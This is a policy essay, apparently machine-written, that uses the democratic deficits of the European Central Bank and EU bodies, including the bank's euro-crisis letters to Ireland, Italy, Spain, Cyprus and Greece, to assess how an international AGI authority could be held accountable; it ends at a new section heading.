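# What the Democratic Deficits of the European Central Bank, the IAEA and EU Agencies Show About an International AGI Authority

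## What a democratic deficit is and what an international AGI authority would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. An international AGI authority would be a body, founded by agreement between states, with binding power over the most advanced AI. It might limit, license, inspect or build such AI. No such body exists, but several bodies have comparable powers in other fields. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and agencies of the European Union (EU) certify aircraft and supervise parts of the financial markets. Critics have long objected that voters cannot hold bodies like these to account. They usually call this the democratic deficit, meaning the gap between a body's power over people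 and those people's ability, through elections and parliaments, to direct, question or replace it.

### The calls of autumn 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official proposal for an AI authority. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the short statement on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. More tentatively, they ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore founding a new international body. This body could write standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene governments when an AI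 system passes a capability threshold, a level of ability, for instance in hacking, above which special rules apply. The statement covers "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, and does not use the term AGI.

The statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 signatory countries a day later, and Regroup Playbook, a UN Foundation newsletter, reported more than 30 later in the autumn.

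The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch list. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a New York University account of that week, says China took the opposite position in reply. The absences matter because the United States and China are home to most of the companies that an authority would have to control. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, observed that the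 governments pushing hardest are mostly consumers of the technology.

On 9 November, France separately published the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands also signed, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings, and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the promises.

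Other proposals come closer to creating an institution. Five days after the Nordic launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, a treaty that sets principles first and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

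On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not say whether that oversight would need a standing body, and the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December 2026, and all member states meet again in May 2027 for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

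Few of these plans contain anything about voters. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, backs Singapore's convention but insists that parliamentarians "must have a structured role in shaping and scrutinizing" it; 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration by 23 November. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, wants global citizens' assemblies on AI and a UN Parliamentary Assembly. Both demands appear in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, and neither has an equivalent in the text that the 22 leaders signed. An essay in IPS Journal raises a more practical difficulty, which is who would represent each state. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree common rules, works because its members hold roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and according to the essay, probably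 none of those ministries could investigate or punish a company.

### Three types of authority

People who call for an international AI body may have any of three different models in mind. An inspectorate would enforce limits: its staff would enter laboratories and data centres, check compliance and report or punish breaches. Støre invoked this model when he compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority of the same kind. A joint project would build advanced AI on behalf of its member states, much as European governments jointly own the physics laboratory CERN. A standards body would write common technical rules and leave enforcement to national regulators. Regroup Playbook favours this last model and points to the International Civil Aviation Organization,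 which grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago and maintains 19 technical annexes that states put into their own law. Each model raises a different accountability problem. An inspectorate holds coercive power and other people's secrets. A joint project would hold the technology itself, along with any wealth or military advantage it brought. A standards body can look harmless while its committees settle questions and legislatures copy the answers into law. The Nordic statement combines standards with verification and does not include building AI.

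### Delegation, insulation and treaty entrenchment

Delegation means that those who hold decision-making power, usually an elected government or parliament, give it to someone else to exercise for them. Governments constantly delegate to ministries, courts and food inspectors, and this is mostly uncontroversial because the legislature can take the power back. In 2002, the political scientists Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet proposed a rough measure of how much power the legislature has given up, which subtracts the controls the delegating side kept from the powers the delegate received. They called the result the delegate's "zone of discretion". Discretion here means freedom to choose between policies rather than apply a fixed rule.

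Insulation is legal protection from instruction, dismissal or budget pressure by elected governments, and it widens that zone by design. Judges are insulated, as are central bankers whom no minister may instruct. Yet in most countries a parliament can amend the statute that protects them, sometimes by a simple majority.

Treaty entrenchment closes that route by fixing a body's mandate in a treaty that can change only with the consent of all or most member states. Voters who want a different mandate must elect a government that supports the change, and that government must then persuade others that answer to different electorates. If each member independently has a 0.9 probability of agreeing to an amendment, 20 members will all agree about 12% of the time, and 30 members about 4% of the time. Real governments bargain and trade favours, so the assumption of independence is crude, but unanimity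 does get harder to reach as membership grows. A mistaken mandate can therefore stay in force after most of the people who live under it have stopped supporting it.

### Can an international body be democratic?

The British politician and scholar David Marquand popularized the phrase "democratic deficit" in 1979, when he wrote about the European Community, the EU's forerunner. The American political theorist Robert Dahl made a broader argument in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999). He took democracy to mean, among other things, popular control over government decisions, and concluded that international organizations cannot be democratic.

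Dahl argued that even in well-established democracies, citizens have little control over foreign policy, because the issues are remote and leaders usually settle them before the public has formed a view. He pointed to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which the US Congress approved in 1993 while much of the public knew little about it. An international organisation puts more steps between voters and decisions. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a government, which sends a delegate, who casts one vote among many on a board, which chooses a director, whose staff decide. For voters to control those decisions, Dahl argued, they would need institutions through which to take part, public debate across borders, parties competing for international office, and enough common identity for the losers to accept defeat. He thought these conditions were very unlikely to come about. There is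 also no neutral way to weigh votes. If states have equal votes, a citizen of a small country counts for many times as much as a citizen of a large one, but if people have equal votes, a few large countries can outvote everybody else.

Dahl called international organisations bureaucratic bargaining systems and objected to presenting them as democracies. He did not conclude that states should abolish them, and thought their benefits might sometimes justify the loss of democracy. Anyone who proposes to hand over power should state that loss openly and show that the gain is larger.

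The EU is the hardest test for Dahl because it has an elected parliament, and the debate about its democratic deficit is the most developed. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix set out the usual charges in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006). Integration has given ministers more power relative to national parliaments, because ministers legislate together in Brussels, where their parliaments cannot easily monitor them. The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this. European elections are fought over national issues, so voters don't get to choose the direction of Europe. Voters also find the institutions remote and hard to understand. As a result, policy drifts away from what most citizens would choose.

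Two scholars had already replied to charges of this sort. Giandomenico Majone, an Italian expert on regulation, argued in *Europe's 'Democratic Deficit'* (1998) that critics were applying the wrong standard. He said the EU mostly regulates, and good regulation needs credibility. An elected government has reasons to break its own long-term promises: it may cut interest rates before an election, or spare a polluter in a marginal constituency. If people expect this, they won't trust the promise in the first place, so governments give the decision to someone who doesn't have the same incentives. In a 2001 article, Majone argued that a delegate appointed to save governments time should do as they wish, but one appointed to make a promise credible must be free to disobey them. He called this second relationship fiduciary, after the trustee who manages property for someone else.

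His condition was that insulated experts decide only questions of efficiency, where a good answer leaves everybody better off. Only a majority can justify a decision that takes from some people to give to others. Experts also owe the public clear objectives, published reasons and judicial review.

That condition is awkward for an AGI authority. Preventing the loss of human control over AI looks like an efficiency question because every country gains, but a ceiling on capability may also freeze the lead of whoever is already ahead, and anyone refused a licence loses a market. The signatories of the Nordic statement acknowledge this when they ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". According to figures a UN envoy gave at Bridgetown, rich countries already have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries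 have six.

Andrew Moravcsik, an American scholar of European integration, took a different view from Majone in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002), arguing that elected governments already control the EU. They wrote its treaties, they sit in the Council that passes its laws, and they must assemble large majorities to act. The EU has a small staff and a budget of little more than one per cent of its members' combined output, and it relies on national administrations to carry out its decisions. The functions that escape direct political control, such as central banking and constitutional adjudication, are ones that most democracies also insulate from it at home. Critics, he said, compare the EU with an ideal that no existing state meets. He argued that the public is apathetic about the EU because it hardly touches the issues voters care about most, which are taxes, pensions, schools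 and health.

Moravcsik's defence thus rests on facts about one organisation that might not hold for another. AI, for example, is no longer obscure. By the UN's count, speakers mentioned it in 128 of the 194 statements at the 2026 General Debate, up from five in 2022. Government speeches are only indirect evidence of what voters care about, but these do not suggest that everyone is happy to leave AI to specialists.

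Follesdal and Hix answered both Majone and Moravcsik. Against Majone, they argued that few policies are purely about efficiency. Most have winners and losers, including many that look technical, and those policies should be decided through politics. Against Moravcsik, they argued that an organisation is not democratic just because its policies match what citizens want, since a benevolent despot's policies might match too. Democracy requires a mechanism that makes the match reliable, and for Follesdal and Hix that mechanism is an open contest between rival leaders and programmes. The contest also shapes opinion. People find out what they want partly by hearing an opposition explain what else is possible, so citizens' silence is poor evidence of consent when there is no opposition.

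The disagreement is mainly about how much of a body's work involves making choices. If the EU or an AGI authority mostly carries out an agreed aim, Majone's trustee is a reasonable model and an opposition would only hinder the work. If it must decide who bears a risk and who profits, the lack of an opposition is a real loss.

### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy here means that people accept a body's right to decide. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of it. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when people accept a decision because they or their chosen representatives took part in it. Output legitimacy comes from results, when people accept a decision because it solves a problem they could not solve alone. Scharpf thought that majority rule needs a strong common identity, because otherwise the minority will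 feel that strangers are governing it. He thought output legitimacy needs only a shared interest, and concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on its results for legitimacy.

An authority meant to prevent AI catastrophe would have to do the same, and it would be harder because its successes would be invisible. The public would see the laboratories it closed and the products it delayed, but would have to trust that it had prevented a disaster.

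Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, added a third ground in a 2013 article. She called it throughput legitimacy, and it concerns what happens inside the institution between input and output: whether its procedures work, whether officials answer for them, whether outsiders can see in, and whether affected groups get a hearing. Schmidt observed that more participation can make up for poorer results, and good results for thin participation, but good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, such as secrecy or favouritism, damages both. Publishing minutes will therefore not give legitimacy to a body that nobody chose and that does not work, although hiding them can destroy the legitimacy of a body that does work.

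Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All three are required, so an agency that publishes a long annual report which nobody can question is transparent but not accountable.

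Bovens distinguishes political forums such as parliaments and ministers, legal forums such as courts, administrative forums such as auditors, professional forums made up of peers, and social forums such as the press and campaign groups. An institution may answer fully to one and hardly at all to another, so calling it "accountable" is vague without specifying to whom and for what. Bovens also warned against assuming that more accountability is better. Officials who must satisfy many forums with conflicting demands can end up pleasing the loudest or doing very little.

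### Five questions

These theories suggest five questions to ask about any international body: who can change its mandate, who appoints and removes its leaders, who sees its information, who can overrule or sue it, and who can leave. The first and last questions are about entrenchment, and the second is about insulation. The third and fourth follow Bovens's stages, from information to consequences.

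Suppose four countries share a lake and sign a treaty creating a Lake Office that can close any factory whose waste makes the water unsafe.

| Question | The Lake Office's rule | What a voter in one country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the mandate? | All four governments together, with the approval of all four parliaments | Elect a government that wants the change and hope that three others agree |
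| Who appoints and removes? | The governments jointly choose a director for a single eight-year term; only the Office's court can dismiss the director, for serious misconduct | Influence one vote in four, once in eight years |
| Who sees the information? | The four environment ministers receive inspection reports in confidence | Read whatever a minister may release |
| Who can overrule or sue? | A factory's owner can sue in the Office's court; no minister or parliament can reverse a closure | Nothing, unless the voter owns the factory |
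| Who can leave? | Any country, on two years' notice, with the loss of its share in the joint waterworks | Vote for a party that promises to leave, and pay the price |

Now the director closes a paper mill that employs 900 people. The workers go to their member of parliament, who questions the minister. The minister has read the report but may not discuss it. The minister can question the director and disagree with the answers, but in Bovens's terms this political forum cannot impose consequences. The legal forum can, but only the owner may bring a case, and the owner might prefer to take the insurance money instead of suing.

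Several changes would reduce the democratic deficit without letting politicians tell the director which mills to close. The Office could publish its reports with trade secrets removed, a joint committee of the four parliaments could question the director in public every year, and the court could hear cases from residents and employees as well as owners. But if ministers could reverse closures, each government would save its own mills and expect the other three to do the same, and the water would get dirtier, as Majone's argument implies.

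The director's discretion also depends on how the treaty defines "unsafe". If the treaty sets a numerical limit, such as milligrams of a chemical per litre, the director has little discretion and the insulation matters less, because the parliaments that ratified the treaty chose the limit. But when the chemistry changes, the limit goes out of date and all four countries must agree on a new one. If the treaty only uses the word "unsafe", the Office can keep up with the science, but the director decides how much risk to accept to protect 900 families' wages. An AGI authority's founders would face the same choice over capability thresholds, where the tests themselves go out of date within months.

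## The European Central Bank and elected governments in the euro crisis

The governments that founded the European Central Bank let it decide what "price stability" means, as the founders of the imaginary Lake Office could let the director decide what "unsafe" means instead of setting a number. Price stability is the bank's primary aim under the EU treaties, and since 2021 the bank has taken it to mean inflation of 2% a year over the medium term. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not put stable prices at risk. This narrow aim is the usual justification for the bank's independence, since a bank that voters cannot control should keep to monetary policy. During the euro crisis, however, it pressed the governments of Ireland, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Greece over matters that included budgets, labour law and international loans.

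### The bank's legal position

The ECB's highest body is the Governing Council, which consists of a six-member Executive Board and the governors of the euro countries' national central banks. The treaties bar the ECB and these national banks, together called the Eurosystem, from seeking or taking instructions from a government or an EU institution. The heads of the EU's governments choose the Executive Board by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single country can block. Board members serve a single eight-year term, so they have no reason to court a government for reappointment. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can dismiss them, and only when the Governing Council or the Board asks it to. Governments appoint the national governors but can remove them only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and a dismissed governor can appeal to the same court.

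Braun (2017), in *Two sides of the same coin*, a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, judged the European Central Bank's (ECB's) independence unrivalled among the world's leading central banks. The US Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's mandate with an ordinary statute, but changing the ECB's mandate requires every EU member state to agree to and ratify a treaty amendment. The treaties let a country leave the EU but contain no procedure for leaving only the euro.

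The argument for these arrangements is the one Majone made about credible promises. Cœuré (2017) made the same case in a speech, *Independence and accountability in a changing world*, as a member of the Executive Board. The treaties also ban "monetary financing", meaning that the Eurosystem may not lend directly to governments. The ban is meant to keep central bankers out of public budgets, but in the crisis it became one of their reasons for taking an interest in those budgets.

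### How emergency lending works

A commercial bank lends out deposits for years at a time, so it never has enough cash to pay all its depositors at once. When many of them withdraw money, it borrows from the central bank. In the euro area it normally does this by pledging collateral, meaning assets such as bonds that the central bank keeps if the bank fails to repay. The central bank accepts only assets above a minimum quality. A bank that has run out of them can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), a loan against weaker collateral.

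The national central bank decides whether to provide emergency liquidity assistance, bears any loss and charges a penalty rate. The ECB's Governing Council also has a say because the loan creates new euros, a currency that other countries share. The ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024) contains the rules now in force.

1. The national central bank reports the details of any ELA loan to the ECB within two business days.
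2. If it expects to lend one bank or banking group more than €500 million, it must tell the Executive Board beforehand.
3. Above €2 billion, the Board decides whether the Governing Council needs to consider the case. The loan can go ahead unless the Council prohibits it within 24 hours.
4. The Council can stop ELA by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast if it finds that the lending interferes with the Eurosystem's tasks.
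5. If the national central bank asks, the Council can instead set a ceiling and agree not to object to lending below it for a short period.

Emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) is only for banks that are short of cash but solvent, meaning their assets still cover their debts. Under the current rules, a bank counts as solvent if its capital meets the legal minimums or if it has a credible prospect of meeting them within 24 weeks, a deadline the ECB's Governing Council can extend in exceptional cases. The ECB wrote its original ELA procedures in 1999 but did not publish them until October 2013, after the Irish and Cypriot crises had peaked.

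The two-thirds requirement gives a country in trouble only limited protection. A little over a third of the votes can stop the Council from withdrawing the loans, but the Council can still cause a crisis by leaving the ceiling unchanged. If depositors are taking out money every day, the banks will soon run out of cash. The government must then close the banks, ration withdrawals or leave the euro by creating its own money. Braun pointed out that no other central bank has such power, because no Federal Reserve decision could eject a state from the United States.

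### Ireland, November 2010

Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers before 2008. When the market collapsed, the government guaranteed nearly all the banks' debts for two years, a step the ECB criticised. The guarantee expired in September 2010, and private lenders did not resume lending. By November the Eurosystem was lending Irish banks about €140 billion, including emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). That was around 85% of Ireland's annual output and a quarter of all the ECB's lending, according to *Irish letters*, the ECB's web page on the affair.

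In October, the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, warned Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that support on this scale could not last. On Friday 19 November he wrote again to say that the Council would authorise more ELA only if Ireland made four commitments in writing (Trichet 2010). Ireland had to ask the Eurogroup, the euro countries' finance ministers, for financial support. The request had to include "decisive actions" on the public finances, structural reforms and the banks, agreed with the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the ECB. Ireland also had to put new capital into weak banks, partly from its own cash reserves, and guarantee that the Central Bank of Ireland would get its ELA back. Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the next week. Lenihan replied that Sunday that Ireland intended to apply.

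Any lender might ask for capital and a repayment guarantee, but budget cuts and structural reforms are much further from a central bank's business. The ECB later told a member of the European Parliament that all four points served to give the Council confidence in the banks' solvency. This has some logic, because a state's guarantee is worth only as much as the state's credit. But by the same logic, a central bank that relies on a government's guarantee can claim an interest in almost anything that government does.

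Ireland received a programme of €67.5 billion in EU and IMF loans, with €6 billion of budget cuts and tax rises in the first year. In *The ECB and Financial Assistance Programmes* (2015), a paper for the European Parliament, the Dublin economist Karl Whelan reported his understanding that the ECB had wanted even faster cuts, although it was lending the Irish state nothing. The ECB also insisted that two failed banks repay their remaining senior bonds in full, while the Irish government and the IMF had wanted the bondholders to take losses. This condition appeared in none of the programme's documents, so Irish voters could not have learned of it from them.

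An election in early 2011 did not change the policy. The new finance minister, Michael Noonan, later testified that he had planned to write off some of the bonds that March and gave up after Trichet warned him of "a bomb going off in Dublin". The amount at stake was about €4 billion, a small part of what the banking crisis cost Ireland. Whelan attributed far more of that cost to the 2008 guarantee, which an Irish government adopted without any threat from the ECB.

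The public did not see the November letter until 6 November 2014, when The Irish Times printed it. TheJournal.ie's *'Take a bailout or we'll cut emergency funding'* reported that the ECB published it with three others that afternoon. The bank had earlier refused to release it. Whelan's *The ECB’s Secret Letter to Ireland* quoted its reasons, including that the confidential exchange was meant to protect monetary policy and help restore investors' confidence. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, then asked the Governing Council to reconsider, but the loan programme was over by the time it did.

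In its press release the ECB (2014) denied that the letter had pushed Ireland into the programme and blamed the scale of the domestic crisis. Whelan agreed that Ireland needed a programme but concluded that the ECB had been decisive in the timing. According to his evidence, the pressure began on 12 November, a week before the letter, after finance officials met at the G20 summit in Seoul. Lenihan told the BBC that "the major force of pressure for a bailout came from the ECB".

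### Italy and Spain, August 2011

The next letters went to prime ministers whose countries were still borrowing on the markets, at rising interest rates. On 5 August 2011 Trichet and Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy who was about to succeed him, wrote to Silvio Berlusconi. In the English text, which Il Diario del Lavoro reproduced, they requested the full liberalisation of local public services and the professions, "large scale privatizations", and a new system of wage bargaining that would let individual firms set their own terms. They also wanted changes to hiring and firing rules, as the BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* reported.

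They even specified the legislative procedure. According to Blitz Quotidiano, they considered it crucial for the government to act by decree law, which takes effect at once, and for parliament to ratify the measures by the end of September. They added that a constitutional reform would be appropriate.

Berlusconi's cabinet adopted a €65 billion decree on 13 August, on top of €80 billion the month before, and brought forward the target for a balanced budget from 2014 to 2013. Parliament turned the decree into law on 14 September. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *La lettera della Bce che cambiò l'Italia*, the newspaper Corriere della Sera published the central bankers' letter on 29 September, so Italians could not read what it had asked for until two weeks after their parliament had voted.

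It is harder to say what the bank threatened. Braun read the letter as making the ECB's purchases of Italian bonds conditional on the reforms. A report on ForexLive (2011), drawing on Corriere della Sera, said the letter did not mention possible ECB aid in exchange for them. The ECB did begin buying Italian and Spanish bonds on 8 August. If there was a bargain, it rested on timing and on what each side could guess, which makes it very difficult for a parliament or a court to examine. Braun also repeated the claim that the bank suspended its purchases when Italy fell short, and that the resulting rise in borrowing costs helped to bring Berlusconi down that November, but called the suspension "purported". The German and French leaders had also told Berlusconi in October that his measures were not enough.

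Trichet wrote to Spain's prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, on the same day he wrote to Berlusconi. The governor of the Bank of Spain also signed the letter. It focused on labour law, calling for firm-level wage bargaining and an end to clauses that tied wages to inflation, and also asked for further budget savings. Zapatero published it in a memoir in 2013, and the ECB released it in 2014. Voters had already removed his party from government in November 2011.

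### Cyprus, March 2013

Cyprus's two largest banks together lost about €4 billion in the Greek debt crisis. One of them, Laiki Bank, relied on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) from October 2011, as the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* describes. In March 2013 the euro countries offered Cyprus a rescue funded partly by a tax on all bank deposits, including small ones. The Cypriot parliament rejected it on 19 March, with no votes in favour.

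Two days later the ECB announced that it would allow ELA at the current level only until Monday 25 March. After that it would consider further lending only if an EU and IMF programme ensured that the banks were solvent. The announcement was public, so people in Cyprus learned of the threat at once and had four days to react.

The government reached a new deal in the early hours of 25 March. It spared deposits up to €100,000, closed Laiki and imposed heavy losses on larger deposits there and at the Bank of Cyprus, which also took over €9.1 billion of Laiki's ELA debt. Parliament's vote thus affected who paid, but Cyprus still had to enter a programme within a week. The public ultimatum was better than Ireland's secret letter because Cypriots could debate the threat their government actually faced, but they had no more power over the deadline than the Irish had.

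### Greece, summer 2015

In Greece the ECB made its demands through decisions about collateral. Greek government bonds had fallen below its minimum credit rating for collateral, and between 2010 and 2015 the ECB granted Greek banks an exemption three times and withdrew it three times. It granted the exemption mostly when it trusted the government to carry out its loan programme. In January 2015 Greeks elected a government led by Syriza, a left-wing party that wanted to renegotiate that programme. On 4 February the ECB withdrew the exemption because it could no longer assume that the programme review would succeed. The Governing Council was reportedly split fairly evenly, and the Greek, Cypriot, Irish and French central bank governors had no vote that month because voting rights rotate.

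From then on Greek banks depended much more heavily on ELA. Depositors were moving money abroad, and for several months the Council kept raising the ELA ceiling. It did not announce these decisions, and the public learned of them through leaks to the financial press. Braun considered this uncertainty the most troubling part of the episode because it strengthened the creditors' bargaining position.

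On 26 June the government broke off talks with its creditors, and the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum for 5 July on their latest proposal. On 28 June the Council refused to raise the ceiling any further. The government closed the banks that day and imposed capital controls, which limited transfers abroad and withdrawals. The banks were still shut on 5 July, when 61% of voters rejected the proposal. The next day the Council left the ceiling unchanged and instructed the Bank of Greece to value part of the banks' collateral more cautiously. At a euro summit on 13 July, Tsipras accepted a new programme, under which Greece received loans in return for austerity and reforms. The Council raised the ceiling three days after the summit, and the banks reopened on 20 July.

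### Did the bank have to do it?

The ECB says it applied general rules in these cases. It treats a national central bank's support for an insolvent bank as a breach of the ban on monetary financing, because the central bank is doing the state's job with newly created money. Cœuré said in 2017 that the ECB's lending conditions were transparent and equal for everyone in the euro area, and that it was not seeking "political buy in". The argument for limits is serious, because if the Governing Council could never refuse, any government could let its banks draw indefinitely on a currency that also belongs to voters in other countries.

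Whelan disputed that the rules had left the ECB no choice in Greece. The ECB had itself become the supervisor of Greece's largest banks and had declared them solvent in late 2014. He also argued that doubts about particular bonds mattered less than the ECB claimed, because earlier emergency liquidity loans had sometimes used a charge over all of a borrower's assets, without listing each one. He proposed instead that the ECB promise to support the banks as long as they stayed solvent, that the euro countries' rescue fund supply any missing capital, and that the ECB stay out of the government's negotiations. Greek banks turned out to need about €14 billion more capital under a severe stress scenario, but Whelan attributed most of that to the bank shutdown itself.

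The ECB's earlier conduct also suggests that the rule leaves it a good deal of discretion. Anglo Irish Bank drew ELA from March 2009 while its losses grew, and Laiki drew it for 17 months before it closed. The European Parliament complained that the ECB had sometimes judged solvency by a bank's capital on a given day and sometimes by forward-looking scenarios. In Greece, judging solvency was partly circular, because the value of much of the banks' collateral depended on the government getting a loan deal, and depositors' willingness to leave money in the banks depended on whether the ECB would keep lending. The Governing Council therefore could not judge whether the banks would survive without first deciding what it would do.

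Braun was more sympathetic than Whelan to the Council's members. Raising the ceiling would have required them to certify that Greece and its banks were solvent while the evidence was getting worse. Holding out a few days beyond 16 July would probably have pushed Greece out of the euro.

The bank can also reply that governments kept a choice. Lenihan could have refused to apply, and The Irish Times' *Letter was the last in a series moving us towards bailout* doubted that the ECB would have carried out its threat. Whelan thought that later events in Cyprus and Greece made the threat look credible. Tsipras refused, with the support of a referendum, but signed eight days after the vote. Signing or closing the banks is still a choice, but voters can judge how a minister made it only if they know the alternatives, which Irish voters didn't learn for four years.

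Other elected governments stood to gain from the ECB's pressure on Greece. Whelan thought the ECB's ability to cut off liquidity was perhaps European governments' main bargaining chip against Greece. Braun thought elected politicians had avoided responsibility and left the "dirty work" to unelected officials. Moravcsik's view that governments control the EU is therefore partly right even here, but the governments in control were those of the creditor countries, which Greek voters could not remove.

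### What the public and Parliament can find out

Greece's former finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, and Fabio De Masi, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the ECB after it refused to give them a legal opinion. Outside lawyers had given the bank the opinion in April 2015, on the Governing Council's authority over lending by national central banks, including ELA. The two men wanted to know whether the bank had exceeded its mandate in Greece, as De Masi's *De Masi/Varoufakis vs. European Central Bank* explains. The bank replied that the opinion was older than the freeze, according to MaltaToday's *EU court denies Varoufakis access to key ECB documents in Greece crisis*.

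The EU's General Court sided with the ECB in March 2019, as Euronews' *EU court shields ECB from disclosing key document in Greek crisis* (2019) reported. On appeal, the Advocate General, a member of the Court of Justice who advises the judges before they rule, supported the plaintiffs. DiEM25, Varoufakis's political movement, celebrated this. The judges nevertheless dismissed the appeal on 17 December 2020, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-342/19 P / Judgment* (2020). The case concerned an exception in the ECB's access rules for documents meant for internal deliberation. The judges did not decide whether the freeze was lawful, and the legal opinion the plaintiffs had requested remained secret.

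The ECB's president answers questions from the European Parliament's economic affairs committee four times a year, in hearings known as the monetary dialogue. The bank also presents an annual report, on which Parliament adopts a resolution, and since 2015 it has published accounts of the Governing Council's monetary policy discussions. In Bovens's terms, members of Parliament can demand explanations and pass judgement but cannot impose consequences. Parliament gives an opinion on candidates for the Executive Board but cannot reject them, and it has no say over the bank's budget.

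Braun called this answerability rather than democratic control, and thought it inadequate for decisions as political as those of the crisis. He recommended that Parliament gain the power to confirm board members, which would need a treaty change, and that the ECB give up any substantive role alongside the Commission and the IMF in bailouts. He also proposed that the European Parliament and the president of the Eurogroup co-sign any letter in which the ECB offers a government support on conditions, and that the bank publish it. The ECB (2017) responded that it was directly accountable to Parliament. Cœuré added that the bank's role in loan programmes came from EU law, which the bank could not change. Curtin (2017) sided with the critics in *‘Accountable Independence’ of the European Central Bank*, observing that citizens now see the bank especially as a promoter of austerity.

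The bank has since become more open in some respects. It published its full ELA agreement in 2017. In July 2022 it created the Transmission Protection Instrument, under which it can buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs rise further than its economic condition justifies. The public eligibility criteria are compliance with EU budget rules, no severe economic imbalances, sustainable public debt, and sound policies, including a country's commitments under the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. A government can learn these criteria before a crisis, and many of the judgements about whether a country meets them come from EU procedures in which elected governments take part. The Governing Council still makes the final decision and treats the criteria as only one input.

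In June 2023 Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, and Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, signed an exchange of letters that made the arrangements for hearings, the annual report and written answers to members' questions more formal. The letters gave Parliament no new power to block or reverse an ECB decision.

The Council revised the ELA agreement again in September 2024. The ECB (2024) highlighted a stricter solvency test, which now includes a bank's leverage ratio (its capital as a share of its total exposures). Under the revised agreement, a national central bank may publish the total of its emergency lending and the ceiling after notifying the Council, but it "should not refer to any assessments or decisions of the Governing Council". The Council can also object to the rest of the announcement. People could therefore learn the size of a ceiling without learning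 why the Council set it at that level. ELA remains the responsibility of national central banks, although both Braun and Whelan had recommended moving it to the ECB to make clear who answers for it. The next review is due by the end of 2027.

### Power from a narrow mandate

The treaties limit the ECB's aims much more tightly than the conditions it can set for its help. Interest rates affect prices through banks, wages, public debt and the rest of the economy, so a central banker can sincerely connect almost any policy to stable prices. Judges have found it difficult to draw a firmer line in disputes over the ECB's bond purchases. Because the bank could withhold help that a country could not do without, it had an influence over pensions, privatisation and wage bargaining that no voter had granted. It could gain this influence without seeking power, and Braun found no sign that it had sought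 it.

An AGI authority could acquire the same kind of power if states came to depend on its licences or computers. Suppose its only task is to prevent dangerous AI, and a government asks for access to a system that its hospitals and tax offices already use. The authority could reasonably ask whether the government's police, army and security budget are fit to protect the system, and make access conditional on changes to all three. Defining the authority's aim narrowly in its treaty would do little to prevent this. The treaty would also have to list the conditions the authority may attach to a licence and require it to publish any others it asks for.

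## The German Constitutional Court and the European Central Bank's bond purchases

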